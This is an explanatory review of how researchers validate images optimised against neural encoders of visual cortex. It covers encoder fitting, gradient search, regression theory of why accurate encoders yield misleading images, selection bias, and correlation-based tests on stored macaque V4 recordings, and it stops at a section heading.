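# Validating model-optimised images: real preferences of the modelled system or artefacts of the model

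## What optimised images are and how they can mislead

A model-optimised image is a picture that a computer search builds to bring a model's output to a chosen level, usually as high as possible. In neuroscience, the model predicts how a neuron or a small region of the brain will respond to an image. Researchers treat the image with the highest predicted response as showing what the neuron prefers, meaning what it responds to most strongly. But the image comes from the model, which may have learned something that is not true of the neuron. Validating an optimised image means testing whether the neuron responds to it as predicted.

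Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, did this work in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. On the first day they showed each mouse 5,000 greyscale photographs for half a second each, while recording the activity of more than 2,000 neurons with a microscope. They showed another 100 photographs ten times each and did not use those to train the model. Overnight they trained the model to predict every neuron's response to an image, chose 150 neurons, and searched for the image with the highest predicted response for each. They called these images most exciting inputs (MEIs). An MEI is the best image only under particular conditions, such as a fixed contrast.

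Many of the MEIs contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, whereas the standard account of V1 predicts a small patch of blurred stripes. That account needs revising for mice if these features reflect the neurons, but not if they reflect the model.

One reason to search for images, rather than show the animal more photographs, is that a recording session can test only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. The model in this experiment took in pictures of 64 by 36 pixels. At 256 shades of grey, the number of possible pictures of that size has more than 5,500 digits, while a session has room for a few thousand pictures. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, add that photographs are ambiguous even when a unit responds to them. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone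 does not show whether the bird or the branch caused the response.

### The encoder

An encoder is a model that predicts how a neuron or brain region will respond to an image. It has two stages. The first turns pixels into a long list of features, such as the amount of vertical edge at a given spot. The second, the readout, uses a set of weights to turn those features into a predicted response, with separate weights for each neuron.

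In the mouse experiment, the first stage was a small convolutional network, which slides the same filters across the whole image, layer upon layer. Walker, Sinz and colleagues trained it from scratch on the mouse recordings. Many other groups have too little data for that, so they take the first stage, or backbone, from a network already trained to classify photographs. They leave the backbone unchanged and fit only the readout. They rely on a rough correspondence between network layers and visual areas, which Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023) review in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*: early layers predict V1 well, middle layers predict the intermediate area V4, and late layers predict inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to objects and faces. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a typical set-up, with responses from five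 macaques to about 1,000 photographs, ten candidate backbones, and a choice of the best-predicting layer for each recording channel.

The usual way to fit a readout is ridge regression:

$$\hat{w} = (\Phi^\top \Phi + \alpha I)^{-1}\,\Phi^\top y$$

Here $\Phi$ is a table with one row per image and one column per feature, $y$ lists the measured responses, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $\alpha$ sets a penalty on large weights. When $\alpha$ is zero, the formula is ordinary least squares, and the weights shrink as $\alpha$ grows. The predicted response to a new image $x$ is $\hat{r}(x) = \hat{w}^\top \phi(x)$, the sum of its features $\phi(x)$, each multiplied by its weight.

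The penalty strongly affects which weights the model learns. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) took about 78,000 features from each stretch of film that their volunteers watched. Two hours of training film, with one measurement every two seconds, gave them about 3,600 measurements. With far more features than measurements, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well. Ridge regression favours small weights, which is sensible for prediction but doesn't guarantee that the model relies on the same features as the brain.

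Their measurements came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygenation that follow neural activity by a few seconds. A scan gives one value per voxel, a block of tissue that measured 3.2 by 3.2 by 2.6 millimetres in this study. Each value therefore pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons or more.

Researchers test an encoder on held-out natural images, which are photographs not used to fit it. The score is normally the correlation between predicted and measured responses. They compare it with a noise ceiling, the highest correlation any model could reach given that responses vary when the same image is repeated. In the macaque recordings used in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), the median ceiling was 0.71 for one animal and 0.83 for the other. The mouse encoder reached 77.8 per cent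 of the maximum possible given the noise in its recordings. Some researchers call an encoder a digital twin once it is accurate enough to replace the animal in simulated experiments. But these scores measure accuracy on photographs, and the search for an optimised image can produce images unlike any photograph.

### The search

The search procedure, activation maximisation, began as a way to inspect artificial networks. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) wanted to see what units deep inside a network had learned from handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. They reasoned that the pattern a unit responds to most could serve as a first approximation to what the unit does. An encoder of the brain is also an artificial network, so the method needed little change to work on one. In *Using deep learning to probe the neural code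 for images in primary visual cortex*, Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019) applied it to an encoder of monkey V1. Shinkle and Lescroart treat the fitted readout as a final layer of the backbone and inspect its units like any others.

The search starts from random noise or a plain grey image. The encoder predicts the response to this image. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train neural networks, then computes the gradient of that prediction, which gives, for each pixel, how much the prediction would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The search shifts each pixel a little in the direction that raises the prediction, then repeats the process.

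$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial \hat{r}(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The step size is $\varepsilon$. The encoder's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the image changes.

Without constraints, this procedure goes wrong in predictable ways. It can often raise the prediction by increasing the contrast of the existing pattern, so Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average strength of the training images. Walker's group adjusted the finished MEIs to a common brightness and contrast. Fine-grained noise is a harder problem. Nguyen and colleagues ran an unconstrained search on the "bell pepper" unit of an image classifier and got a speckled pattern that no person would recognise, although the network classified it as a bell pepper. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace part of the speckle to operations inside convolutional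 networks that skip or pool pixels and leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but they say it is not yet fully explained.

The common remedies all narrow the range of images the search can reach. Walker's group blurred the image after every step, reducing the blur as the search went on. Shinkle and Lescroart shifted the image, rotated it by up to five degrees and rescaled it by up to five per cent before each step, so that only patterns able to survive small movements could build up. A stronger remedy is to search through a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images. The generator's limits and tendencies, called the generator prior, then determine which images are available. Constraints like these can remove real preferences along with the noise. For example, blurring also discourages genuine edges, as Olah and colleagues point out, and many V1 neurons respond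 to edges.

Studies differ in when they stop optimising an image. Erhan and colleagues stopped when the activation had almost stopped rising, and Shinkle and Lescroart stopped after 2,500 steps. Kindel and colleagues chose a target firing rate in advance and adjusted the image to bring the response towards it, a method that can produce images for any level of response, including the peak.

### Two claims about one picture

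The encoder responds strongly to a finished MEI almost by construction, and anyone who has the encoder can check this in a fraction of a second. The more interesting claim is that the neuron also responds strongly, which can only be established by recording from that neuron while the animal is shown the image. The measured response is the ground truth. A property of the image that raises the encoder's prediction but not the neuron's response is an artefact.

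Walker, Sinz and colleagues wrote that their models' predictions "require experimental verification", because deep networks may not generalise to images whose statistics differ from those of their training set. After generating the most exciting inputs (MEIs), they tested them on the same neurons over the following days.

When the search runs directly on a unit of an artificial network, the two claims are the same. The bell-pepper speckle excites the bell-pepper unit, so it is not an artefact, even though it looks little like a vegetable. Appearance is therefore weak evidence of whether an image is an artefact. A strange image may show a real preference, and a recognisable one from an encoder of the brain may fail to excite the neuron.

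Even an image that truly maximises a unit's response can lead readers to infer too much about what the unit prefers. For one unit that Olah and colleagues studied, the optimised image resembled the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they made the search return several different images, some had no eyes, but all had fur. The photographs that excited the unit were broadly consistent with a preference for fur, and included one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. An optimised image can also excite units other than its target. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for a classifier's "hartebeest" unit is likely to excite the "impala" unit as well.

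### Four sources of error

An optimised image can mislead when the encoder is wrong, when the image's content comes from the generator prior, when the search stops at a poor maximum, or when noise and selection affect the measurements.

Encoder error is the most troublesome, because a better search only exploits it more thoroughly. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, fitted two encoders to the same neurons in face-responsive patches of macaque IT. Both predicted responses to held-out photographs about equally well, but images made with one emphasised the texture of hair and fur, while images made with the other emphasised the contours of whole faces and controlled the neurons' firing far better. Hair and faces often appear in the same photographs, so an encoder can predict a face-responsive neuron's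 firing fairly well from hair. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, trace such failures to features that vary so little across photographs that the regression barely constrains their weights.

The two encoders differed in how their backbones were trained. The better encoder's backbone had undergone adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the small change to a training image that most disrupts the network's output, then trains the network to give the right answer despite that change. The technique is a response to adversarial examples, such as a slightly altered photograph of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich".

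The generator prior can mislead in a different way, by limiting which images can appear. A generator that could produce only faces would return a face even for a neuron that responds to any dark round spot. Nguyen and colleagues warn that with a powerful prior it is unclear whether a visual feature came from the prior, the network under study or both. They also tested their own generator and found it less restrictive than one might fear, since it could produce blurry, cut-up and colour-swapped pictures when the network responded to them.

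Gradient ascent finds a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. A search that starts close to a vertical bar can settle on the bar and never reach the corner that would have doubled the prediction. The usual check is to repeat the search from different starting images. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per unit, kept the best result, and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. The mouse MEIs were similarly stable. Such agreement is evidence that the search worked, but it doesn't test whether the encoder is accurate, because every search uses the same encoder.

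Noisy measurements can also mislead, because a neuron that happens to fire vigorously the one time it sees an image will seem to prefer that image. Walker's group therefore showed each MEI 20 times. The choice of neurons can mislead too, and is easier to overlook. The group kept neurons that responded reliably and that both their encoder and a simpler linear model predicted reasonably well, then took the 150 for which the encoder had the largest advantage. This is a reasonable way to choose neurons for a demanding experiment, but it means that the corners and checkerboards come from a favourable sample of V1, and the results don't show how common they are in the rest of it.

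### Two meanings of "spurious"

Researchers use the word "spurious" for two different faults. Wang applies it to encoders that score equally well but rely on different features, some of which the neuron does not use. For example, an encoder of a face-responsive neuron might rely on hair texture when the neuron does not.

The other use concerns features that merely accompany a class label. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. When they erased the bird by hand from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird. Branches are a spurious sign of birds, but this network does depend on them, so the optimised images represented the network accurately and exposed its mistake.

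Comparing predicted and measured responses in a validation experiment reveals the fault in only one of the two cases. If the encoder relies on a feature that the neuron ignores, the neuron will respond less than predicted. The captioning network responds to a bare branch as predicted, so the fault appears only when someone checks the picture for a bird.

The distinction also limits a well-known argument for optimised images. Olah and colleagues recommend them because a search separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely correlate with them. That holds for the network used in the search. When that network is an encoder, the search isolates the causes of the encoder's prediction. Hair texture, for example, can affect that prediction without affecting the neuron.

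## Theory: why an accurate encoder can produce the wrong image

An encoder can predict responses to photographs almost perfectly and still produce an optimised image that barely excites the neuron. This can happen even in linear regression, when some features hardly vary from one photograph to the next. A wrong weight on such a feature barely reduces the encoder's accuracy on photographs, but a search for the optimal image can increase that feature as far as the search limits allow.

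### A neuron with two features

Suppose that a neuron's response really is a weighted sum of features, $w^\top x$. Here $x$ is the list of feature values that an image produces, each counted from its average over photographs, and $w$ holds the true weights. Regression on noisy recordings returns slightly different weights, $v = w + e$, where $e$ is the error. For a single image the encoder's prediction is off by $e^\top x$, and the average squared error over photographs is

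$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v^\top x - w^\top x)^2\big] = e^\top S e$$

$S$ is the covariance matrix of the features, a table of how much each feature varies across photographs and how much each pair varies together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula multiplies each squared weight error by the variance of its feature and adds up the results. Weight errors on features with little variance therefore barely affect the score.

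The search instead maximises the prediction among images of length one, meaning that the squared feature values sum to one (a rough stand-in for fixed contrast). The prediction is highest when $x$ points the same way as $v$, so the optimised image is $v/|v|$, a formula that does not include $S$.

A small example shows how far apart the two rules can be. Let one feature be shading, the broad pattern of light and dark, with a variance of 1 across photographs. Let the other be fine grain, with a variance of only 0.01. The neuron responds to shading and ignores grain, so $w = (1, 0)$. The encoder has the right weight for shading and a badly wrong one for grain, $v = (1, 2)$. Its squared error on photographs is $2^2 \times 0.01 = 0.04$, against a response variance of 1, and its predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at

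$$\frac{w^\top S v}{\sqrt{(w^\top S w)(v^\top S v)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.04}} \approx 0.98$$

The optimised image of length one is $(0.45, 0.89)$, which is mostly grain. The encoder predicts a response of 2.24 to it, but the neuron's response is only 0.45. The right image, pure shading, would have given 1. In photographs, grain typically departs from its average by 0.1, so the optimised image has about nine times the usual amount. No realistic set of test photographs would include anything like it.

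The optimised image achieves a fraction of the best possible response equal to the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $v$, which is 0.45 here. The correlation on photographs has the same formula, except that $S$ weights every term. The two numbers are equal when all features vary equally, but can differ widely otherwise.

The effect of an error also depends on which feature it affects. Suppose there is a third feature, colour, which has a variance of 1 and which the neuron also ignores. An encoder with no error on grain but a weight of 0.2 on colour has the same squared error of 0.04 and the same correlation of 0.98, but its optimised image drives the neuron to 0.98 of the best response. Ranked by accuracy on photographs, this encoder would tie with the one that produced grain.

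### Limiting the search to what photographs contain

An obvious remedy is to restrict unusual features more tightly during the search. The limit $x^\top S^{-1} x \le 1$ does this by measuring each feature in units of its own natural variation, so 0.1 of grain counts as much towards the limit as 1 of shading. The best image under this limit is $Sv/\sqrt{v^\top S v}$, which in the example is $(0.98, 0.02)$. The neuron's response to this image is 0.98, and the highest attainable response is 1.

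That 0.98 equals the correlation on photographs because of a general rule. For any linear neuron and any linear encoder, the image optimised under this limit achieves a fraction of the best attainable response that exactly equals the encoder's correlation with the neuron on photographs. Accuracy on photographs therefore guarantees a good optimised image, but only as compared with other images that have a natural mix of features.

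The proviso matters if the neuron prefers a rare feature. Swapping the two sets of weights gives a neuron with $w = (1, 2)$, which responds strongly to grain, and an encoder with $v = (1, 0)$, which gives grain no weight. The correlation on photographs is still 0.98. Under the natural limit, the search returns pure shading, for which the encoder predicts a response of 1 and the neuron responds at 1. A validation experiment would therefore confirm the prediction, even though an image of the same length with more grain would have driven the neuron to 2.24.

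| Neuron's weights | Encoder's weights | Limit on the search | Image found (shading, grain) | Predicted response | Neuron's response | Best response under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | Length one | (0.45, 0.89) | 2.24 | 0.45 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | Natural variation | (0.98, 0.02) | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | Length one | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2.24 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | Natural variation | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |

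A better encoder wouldn't solve this. Even if the encoder had the neuron's true weights of $(1, 2)$, the search under the natural limit would still return $(0.98, 0.02)$, an image with almost no grain, because the limit determines the result. Blurring and generators trained on photographs restrict a search in a similar but less precise way, so a natural-looking optimised image is weak evidence that the neuron prefers natural-looking images.

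### Where the wrong weights come from

A weight of 2 where the truth is 0 looks like a gross error, but regression makes errors of this size routinely on features with little variance. With $p$ training photographs, uncorrelated features and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the recordings, ordinary least squares gives the weight on a feature of variance $\lambda$ an error whose own variance is about

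$$\frac{\sigma^2}{p\lambda}$$

With 1,000 photographs and a noise variance of 1, equal to that of the neuron's response, the typical error in a feature's weight is 0.03 for a feature with a variance of 1, 0.3 for one with a variance of 0.01, and 2 for one with a variance of 0.00025. Each of these features adds the same amount to the squared prediction error, $\lambda \times \sigma^2/(p\lambda) = \sigma^2/p$, or 0.001. A nearly correct weight and a wildly wrong one can therefore affect the score on photographs equally, because a feature's low variance increases the squared error in its weight and reduces the effect of that error on predictions by the same factor.

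The same failure can occur when every weight is only slightly wrong. If we replace the one grain feature with 400 similar ones, each with a variance of 0.01 and a weight error of only 0.1, the squared error on photographs is still 0.04 and the length of $v$ is still $\sqrt5$. The neuron again responds at 0.45 to an image that is predicted to give 2.24. Encoders with tens of thousands of features could easily contain this many small errors.

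Ridge regression, the usual method for fitting encoders, reduces the problem at a price. *Need We Teach Foundation Models What is a Generative Image?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated pictures, describes how the method works direction by direction: it divides by the variance in that direction plus the penalty, and the penalty keeps the division from blowing up background noise. For a feature of variance $\lambda$ and a penalty $\alpha$, the fitted weight is on average the true weight multiplied by $p\lambda/(p\lambda+\alpha)$, and noise adds an error of variance

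$$\frac{\sigma^2\,p\lambda}{(p\lambda+\alpha)^2}$$

With a penalty of 10 and the same 1,000 photographs, the typical noise error on the rarest feature falls from 2 to 0.05. But the fit also shrinks any true weight on that feature to 2.4 per cent of its value, so the encoder will almost entirely miss a real response to it. The noise error is largest where $p\lambda$ equals $\alpha$, here at a variance of 0.01. Features with much higher variance get accurate weights, and those with much lower variance get weights near zero.

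So the penalty removes only some of the invented preferences, and it makes the model miss some real ones. A thousand of those rarest features, each with a typical error of 0.05, together give $e$ a length of about 1.5. For the neuron that responds only to shading, the length-one image would then produce little more than half of the best response.

These formulas assume that the training photographs show the true variance of every feature. That assumption fails when features outnumber photographs, as they do in most encoders, because a small sample misses some directions altogether. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, applied a theory from statistical physics that covers this case. They split the features into uncorrelated directions and wrote the prediction error as a sum over them:

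$$E_g(p) = C \sum_i \frac{W_i}{(1 + p\lambda_i/\kappa)^2}$$

$W_i$ is the share of the neural response that lies along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the features vary along it. The effective penalty $\kappa$ is the penalty the researcher chose plus an amount that depends on all the directions and the size of the training set. The factor $C$ is the same for every direction. When $p\lambda_i$ equals $\kappa$, the remaining error per unit of response is a quarter of its value for a direction the regression has not learned at all, and when $p\lambda_i$ is nine times $\kappa$, it is a hundredth.

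Canatar and colleagues checked the formula on 516 layers from 32 networks, using published recordings from macaque visual cortex. Predicted and actual errors agreed closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for V4 and IT, where the data covered 3,200 pictures of objects, and 0.9 for V1 and V2, where the data covered only 135 textures. Layers with similar total error often differed in whether most of it lay in a few directions or was spread over many, which a single score does not show. Their theory concerns prediction on images like the training set, and they did not make optimised images, but the way error is spread over directions determines where a search will go wrong.

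There is some evidence that the backbones in use have many rare directions with no counterpart in the brain. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, cites an experiment by Muzellec and Kar, who reversed the usual regression and predicted the networks' units from neurons. This proved harder than predicting neurons from units, which suggests that the networks represent things the recorded neurons do not. Mineault adds that networks have many dimensions that each carry little variance and so have little effect on measures weighted by variance. Adversarially trained networks were easier to predict from neurons, which fits the idea that ordinary training leaves networks with more brittle features.

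### Three puzzles from the recordings

Wang and colleagues developed their regression account to explain three results from recordings that tested how well encoders of similar accuracy could control neurons. First, encoders that predicted well did not always control neurons well. Second, the encoders that failed tended to produce fine-grained changes to the image, which had little effect on the neurons. Third, and most oddly, some encoders that could not drive neurons with their own images could still predict which images from other encoders would succeed.

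The two-feature example reproduces all three. Its encoder predicts the neuron's responses to photographs at 0.98 but controls the neuron badly. Its optimised image is mostly grain because photographs constrain the weights on grain least. According to Wang and colleagues, high-frequency components (fine detail) also contribute little variance in real photographs.

The third puzzle arises because an encoder can correctly predict responses to images that it could never have produced. Suppose a better encoder makes a series of images from pure shading, at strengths of 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1. None of them contains grain, so the faulty encoder's bad weight on grain has no effect, and it predicts every response correctly. But it wrongly ranks one of its own images above the strongest of these. It predicts a response of 2.24 to its own image and 1 to the shading image, while the neuron's actual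 responses are 0.45 and 1.

The explanation assumes, as Wang and colleagues state, that the neurons' true tuning lies mainly in directions along which natural images vary. The regression does not guarantee this. If a neuron were tuned to fine grain, the same encoder might produce the right image. Fine-grained images had only a weak effect in the recordings, which supports the assumption for the neurons tested, but only for the fine-grained patterns that those encoders produced.

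They also used random matrix theory, the mathematics of large tables of random numbers, to predict which weights will be most error-prone, and therefore when control will fail, from the number of training images, the number of features and how noisy the neuron is. The simpler formulas above suggest that more images or less noise should shrink the errors, and that extra features with little variance should add to their total. This work appeared as a conference poster in May 2026, and its abstract states the predictions in words, with no numbers to compare against recordings. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) provides the mathematics needed for such a comparison in more general form. It develops a theory of ridge regression on any fixed set of features, which is what a frozen backbone supplies.

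A direct test would be to fit encoders of the same neuron to 500, 1,000 and 5,000 photographs and make optimised images from each. If noise in the weights causes the wrong images, then images from encoders fitted to more photographs should control the neuron better, even where the encoders' score on photographs has almost stopped rising.

### What a linear account leaves out

More photographs would not help if the backbone lacks a feature that the neuron uses. If a neuron responds to faces and the backbone represents hair but not face outlines, a million photographs will only make the weight on hair more precise. This error comes from the photographs and the backbone, and the formulas for noise do not cover it.

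Real neurons are also not linear, even in well-chosen features. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) gives the example of a simulated energy unit, which responds equally to a pattern and to its negative. A classic way to find what a neuron prefers is to show it random noise and average the stimuli that precede its spikes. If firing rises with the match to some pattern, the average recovers that pattern. For the energy unit, stimuli and their negatives cancel in the average, which had a correlation of only 0.061 with the true pattern. A method that looks for directions in which the spike-triggering stimuli have unusual variance recovered the pattern with a correlation of 0.989. Encoders avoid this problem when their backbone already contains a suitable nonlinear feature, but in the linear account that is only an assumption.

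The account also assumes that the search can change features freely, whereas a real search changes pixels. If $J$ is the matrix of how much each feature changes with each pixel, the search moves the pixels along $J^\top v$ and the features along $JJ^\top v$, and $J$ itself changes as the image changes. Some combinations of features can't be reached because no image produces them. Others are easy to reach because a faint pattern of pixels changes them a lot, and adversarial examples exploit this sensitivity. Adversarial training reduces it, which may be part of why encoders with adversarially trained backbones control neurons better. Another possible reason is that, as Canatar and colleagues found, such training aligned the networks' main directions better with activity in early visual cortex.

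An optimised image's distance from the photographs also matters. In a linear model, moving twice as far in one direction doubles the effect, so even the faulty encoder's images change the neuron's response in the right direction, at a fifth of the predicted rate. Real neurons saturate, and some stop firing when a stimulus moves too far. In artificial networks, distance can even change the kind of effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector, a list of numbers to add to a language model's internal activity, that steered the model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Moving an image in a given direction may likewise have a different effect far from the photographs than it does near them.

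*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of how much a linear match can establish. It proves that if two networks solve a hard enough task using no more units than the task requires, and a linear map relates their activity in two adjacent layers, then the individual units in the earlier layer must also match, up to rescaling. The proof relies on the kink in the response of a common type of artificial unit, which outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. No linear map can remove a kink, so if the layers match both before and after the thresholds, the kinks must fall in the same places, which determines the individual units. For less demanding tasks, the fraction of units that match is at least the number the task requires divided by the number in the layer.

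Brains and backbones are some way from meeting these conditions, which would leave little room for an encoder's features to be arbitrary. The basic theorem requires an exact match on every input in the task. Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions that tolerate small errors, but networks explain only about half of the variance of IT neurons, by Mineault's estimate. The theorem is also about whether two systems have the same units, but in the shading-and-grain example the features are exactly right and the error is in the fitted weights, so noisy recordings would produce it even with a perfect backbone.

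### Why the winning image disappoints

Even an encoder with no particular bias towards fine grain will tend to overpredict the response to its top-ranked image, because that image was selected for its high prediction. Suppose each prediction equals the true response plus an independent error that averages zero. Images rank highest partly because they evoke strong responses and partly because their errors happen to be large and positive, so the top image's true response will usually be lower than predicted.

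Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which deals with business decisions. In their simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and an analyst's estimates of them are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The effect shrinks when one option really is better than the rest, though more slowly than the paper first reported. A correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 when they are two apart.

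Suppose a search considers 10,000 candidate images whose true responses follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the encoder's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Predictions then correlate with true responses at 0.89. On average, the highest prediction will be about 4.3, and the true response to that image will be about 3.4. The prediction is about a quarter too high, but the image is still a good choice, because the strongest true response among the 10,000 images averages only 3.85. A response below the prediction therefore doesn't prove that an image is an artefact, and the image may be close to the best available.

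Smith and Winkler propose shrinking the estimates by Bayesian methods before choosing. In the example, the right correction multiplies every prediction by 0.8, the share of the variance in the predictions that comes from real differences between images. The top prediction becomes 3.4, which matches what the neuron gives on average, so the disappointment disappears. The same image still wins because the correction doesn't change the ranking.

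Picking the image with the highest predicted response introduces no bias, however many candidates there are, if the predictor is calibrated. A predictor is calibrated if, among all the images for which it predicts a given response, the average true response equals that prediction. Regression tends towards calibration because minimising squared error penalises predictions that are systematically too high or too low. But a predictor is calibrated only for a particular population of images, which for an encoder is photographs.

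The encoder that overweights grain shows how little calibration on photographs can help once a search goes beyond them. If its features are normally distributed, its predictions for photographs are only 4 per cent too extreme, and dividing them by 1.04 calibrates them perfectly. A researcher could then pick the photograph with the highest prediction out of millions, and the neuron's expected response would match that prediction. But the same correction only lowers the prediction for the optimised image from 2.24 to 2.15, while the neuron's actual response is 0.45.

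Selection can also exaggerate a neuron's response to a photograph. When the neuron's best photograph is chosen from thousands shown once each, it ranks first partly because of noise, so the comparison might unfairly favour it over an optimised image. Showing both images again and comparing only the new responses removes this bias.

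## Stored recordings: how well encoders predict responses to synthetic images

The easiest way to test an encoder on images other than photographs is to use existing recordings. Several groups have published responses to both photographs and synthetic (computer-generated) images. Anyone can fit an encoder to the responses to the photographs, then compare its predictions for the synthetic images with the recorded responses. Researchers found some of these synthetic images by searching with an earlier encoder, and designed others, such as gratings and noise, by hand. Researchers call both kinds out-of-distribution because they differ systematically from the encoder's training images.

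### Correlation and the noise ceiling

The usual score is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predicted and measured responses, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation at all. Researchers estimate the noise ceiling on this score from repeated showings of the same images. They split the repeats at random into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across images. If that correlation is $c$, the reliability of the average over all the repeats is

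$$\frac{2c}{1+c}$$

The Spearman-Brown correction estimates the reliability of the full data from the correlation between its two halves. Reliability is the share of the variance in the measured responses that comes from differences between images. The noise ceiling on the correlation is the square root of the reliability. For example, if the halves correlate at 0.325, the reliability is 0.49 and a perfect encoder would score 0.70. An encoder that scores 0.56 has reached 80 per cent of the ceiling.

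### Scale, range and pooling

Correlation does not depend on scale. If a neuron fires 5, 10 and 20 spikes per second to three images and the encoder predicts 10, 20 and 40, the correlation is exactly 1. This matters for optimised images, where the claim is often that the neuron responds as strongly as predicted. The shading-and-grain encoder from the previous section overpredicted the response to its own optimised image fivefold. If we showed that image at a series of strengths, responses would increase linearly with predictions, and the correlation would still be 1.

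Correlation does depend on range. If the standard deviation of the predictions shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its value over all images, while the encoder's errors stay the same size, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

An encoder that scores 0.8 over all images scores only 0.37 on a set with 30 per cent of the spread, although its predictions for individual images are no less accurate. A set of only optimised images can easily be this narrow, because the search has pushed every prediction towards the top of the range.

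Dividing by the noise ceiling removes part of this effect, because responses to a narrow set are also less reliable. The table's values are calculated on the assumption that half of the variance unexplained by the encoder is noise and half is the encoder's error.

| Image set | Correlation | Noise ceiling | Correlation divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Set with 30 per cent of the spread | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

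Pooling sets of images can instead inflate the score. For example, one set might drive a neuron to 10 spikes per second on average and another to 30, with a standard deviation of 5 within each set. An encoder might predict the two averages correctly but none of the differences within each set, where its predictions vary at random with the same standard deviation. Its correlation with the responses would be zero within either set but 0.80 over both together.

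A correlation on synthetic images is therefore much more informative when reported with a few other numbers. The line that best predicts measured responses from predicted ones should have a slope near 1 and an offset near 0. The slope would be 0.5 for the encoder whose predictions were twice as large as they should be. Narrowing the range of predictions doesn't change the slope, though it makes the slope harder to estimate. The slope doesn't protect against pooling, since the encoder that captured only the two averages would have a pooled slope of 0.8. That fault appears only in the correlation within each set, which is worth reporting along with the spread of predictions within each set.

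### Thirty-eight networks and macaque V4

Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, tested encoders with 38 different backbones on recordings from area V4 of three macaques. The recordings came from a closed-loop experiment that Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo published in 2019. The animals saw 640 greyscale "natural" images, each a composite of a computer-rendered object, such as a face, a car or a table, at a random position, size and angle on an unrelated photographic background. They also saw synthetic images optimised using an encoder with AlexNet, an early image classifier, as its backbone. Some were optimised to excite one recording site as strongly as possible, and others to excite one site while keeping its recorded neighbours quiet. The synthetic images contained curves and textures but no nameable objects. The animals saw each image 31 to 51 times,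 and the response was the spike count from 70 to 170 milliseconds after it appeared.

For each backbone, Ren and Bashivan fitted a readout on responses to natural images, then used it to predict responses to held-out natural images and to the synthetic ones. With ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to natural images exceeded 0.6 at 85 per cent of sites and never fell below 0.4. For synthetic images, it exceeded 0.6 at 38 per cent of sites and fell below 0.4 at 40 per cent. Across all 38 backbones, scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on natural images and from 0.35 to 0.61 on synthetic ones.

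Noise doesn't explain a drop this large. Ren and Bashivan did not divide by a noise ceiling, but they analysed only sites with a reliability above 0.7, which puts the ceiling at 0.84 or higher. Of 232 sites, 224 passed this cut-off for natural images and 145 for synthetic ones, so the two percentages describe somewhat different groups of sites.

A narrow range of predicted responses is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Averaged over backbones, the score fell from about 0.78 to 0.49. By the formula above, this would happen with no loss of accuracy if predictions for the synthetic images had 45 per cent of the spread of those for natural images. Narrowing that severe is less likely because each site saw images optimised for many other sites, including some meant to keep its response low. The correlations alone can't rule it out, but a slope for each site would help.

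The gap also varied between animals and was smaller in one monkey, whose recorded neurons responded to areas further from the centre of gaze. Many of this monkey's synthetic images also covered less of the picture. Ren and Bashivan suggest that larger images may evoke more complex activity, which the encoders capture less well.

They then fitted a readout to the synthetic images instead. It predicted responses to other synthetic images better than the original readout had, but hardly transferred to natural ones. ResNet50's features could therefore predict responses to either set fairly well, but with different weights. This would happen if each set of images left many weights almost unconstrained, as in the regression account. It would also happen if the backbone lacked the features V4 uses and the regression found a different substitute for them in each set.

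### Which encoders lost least

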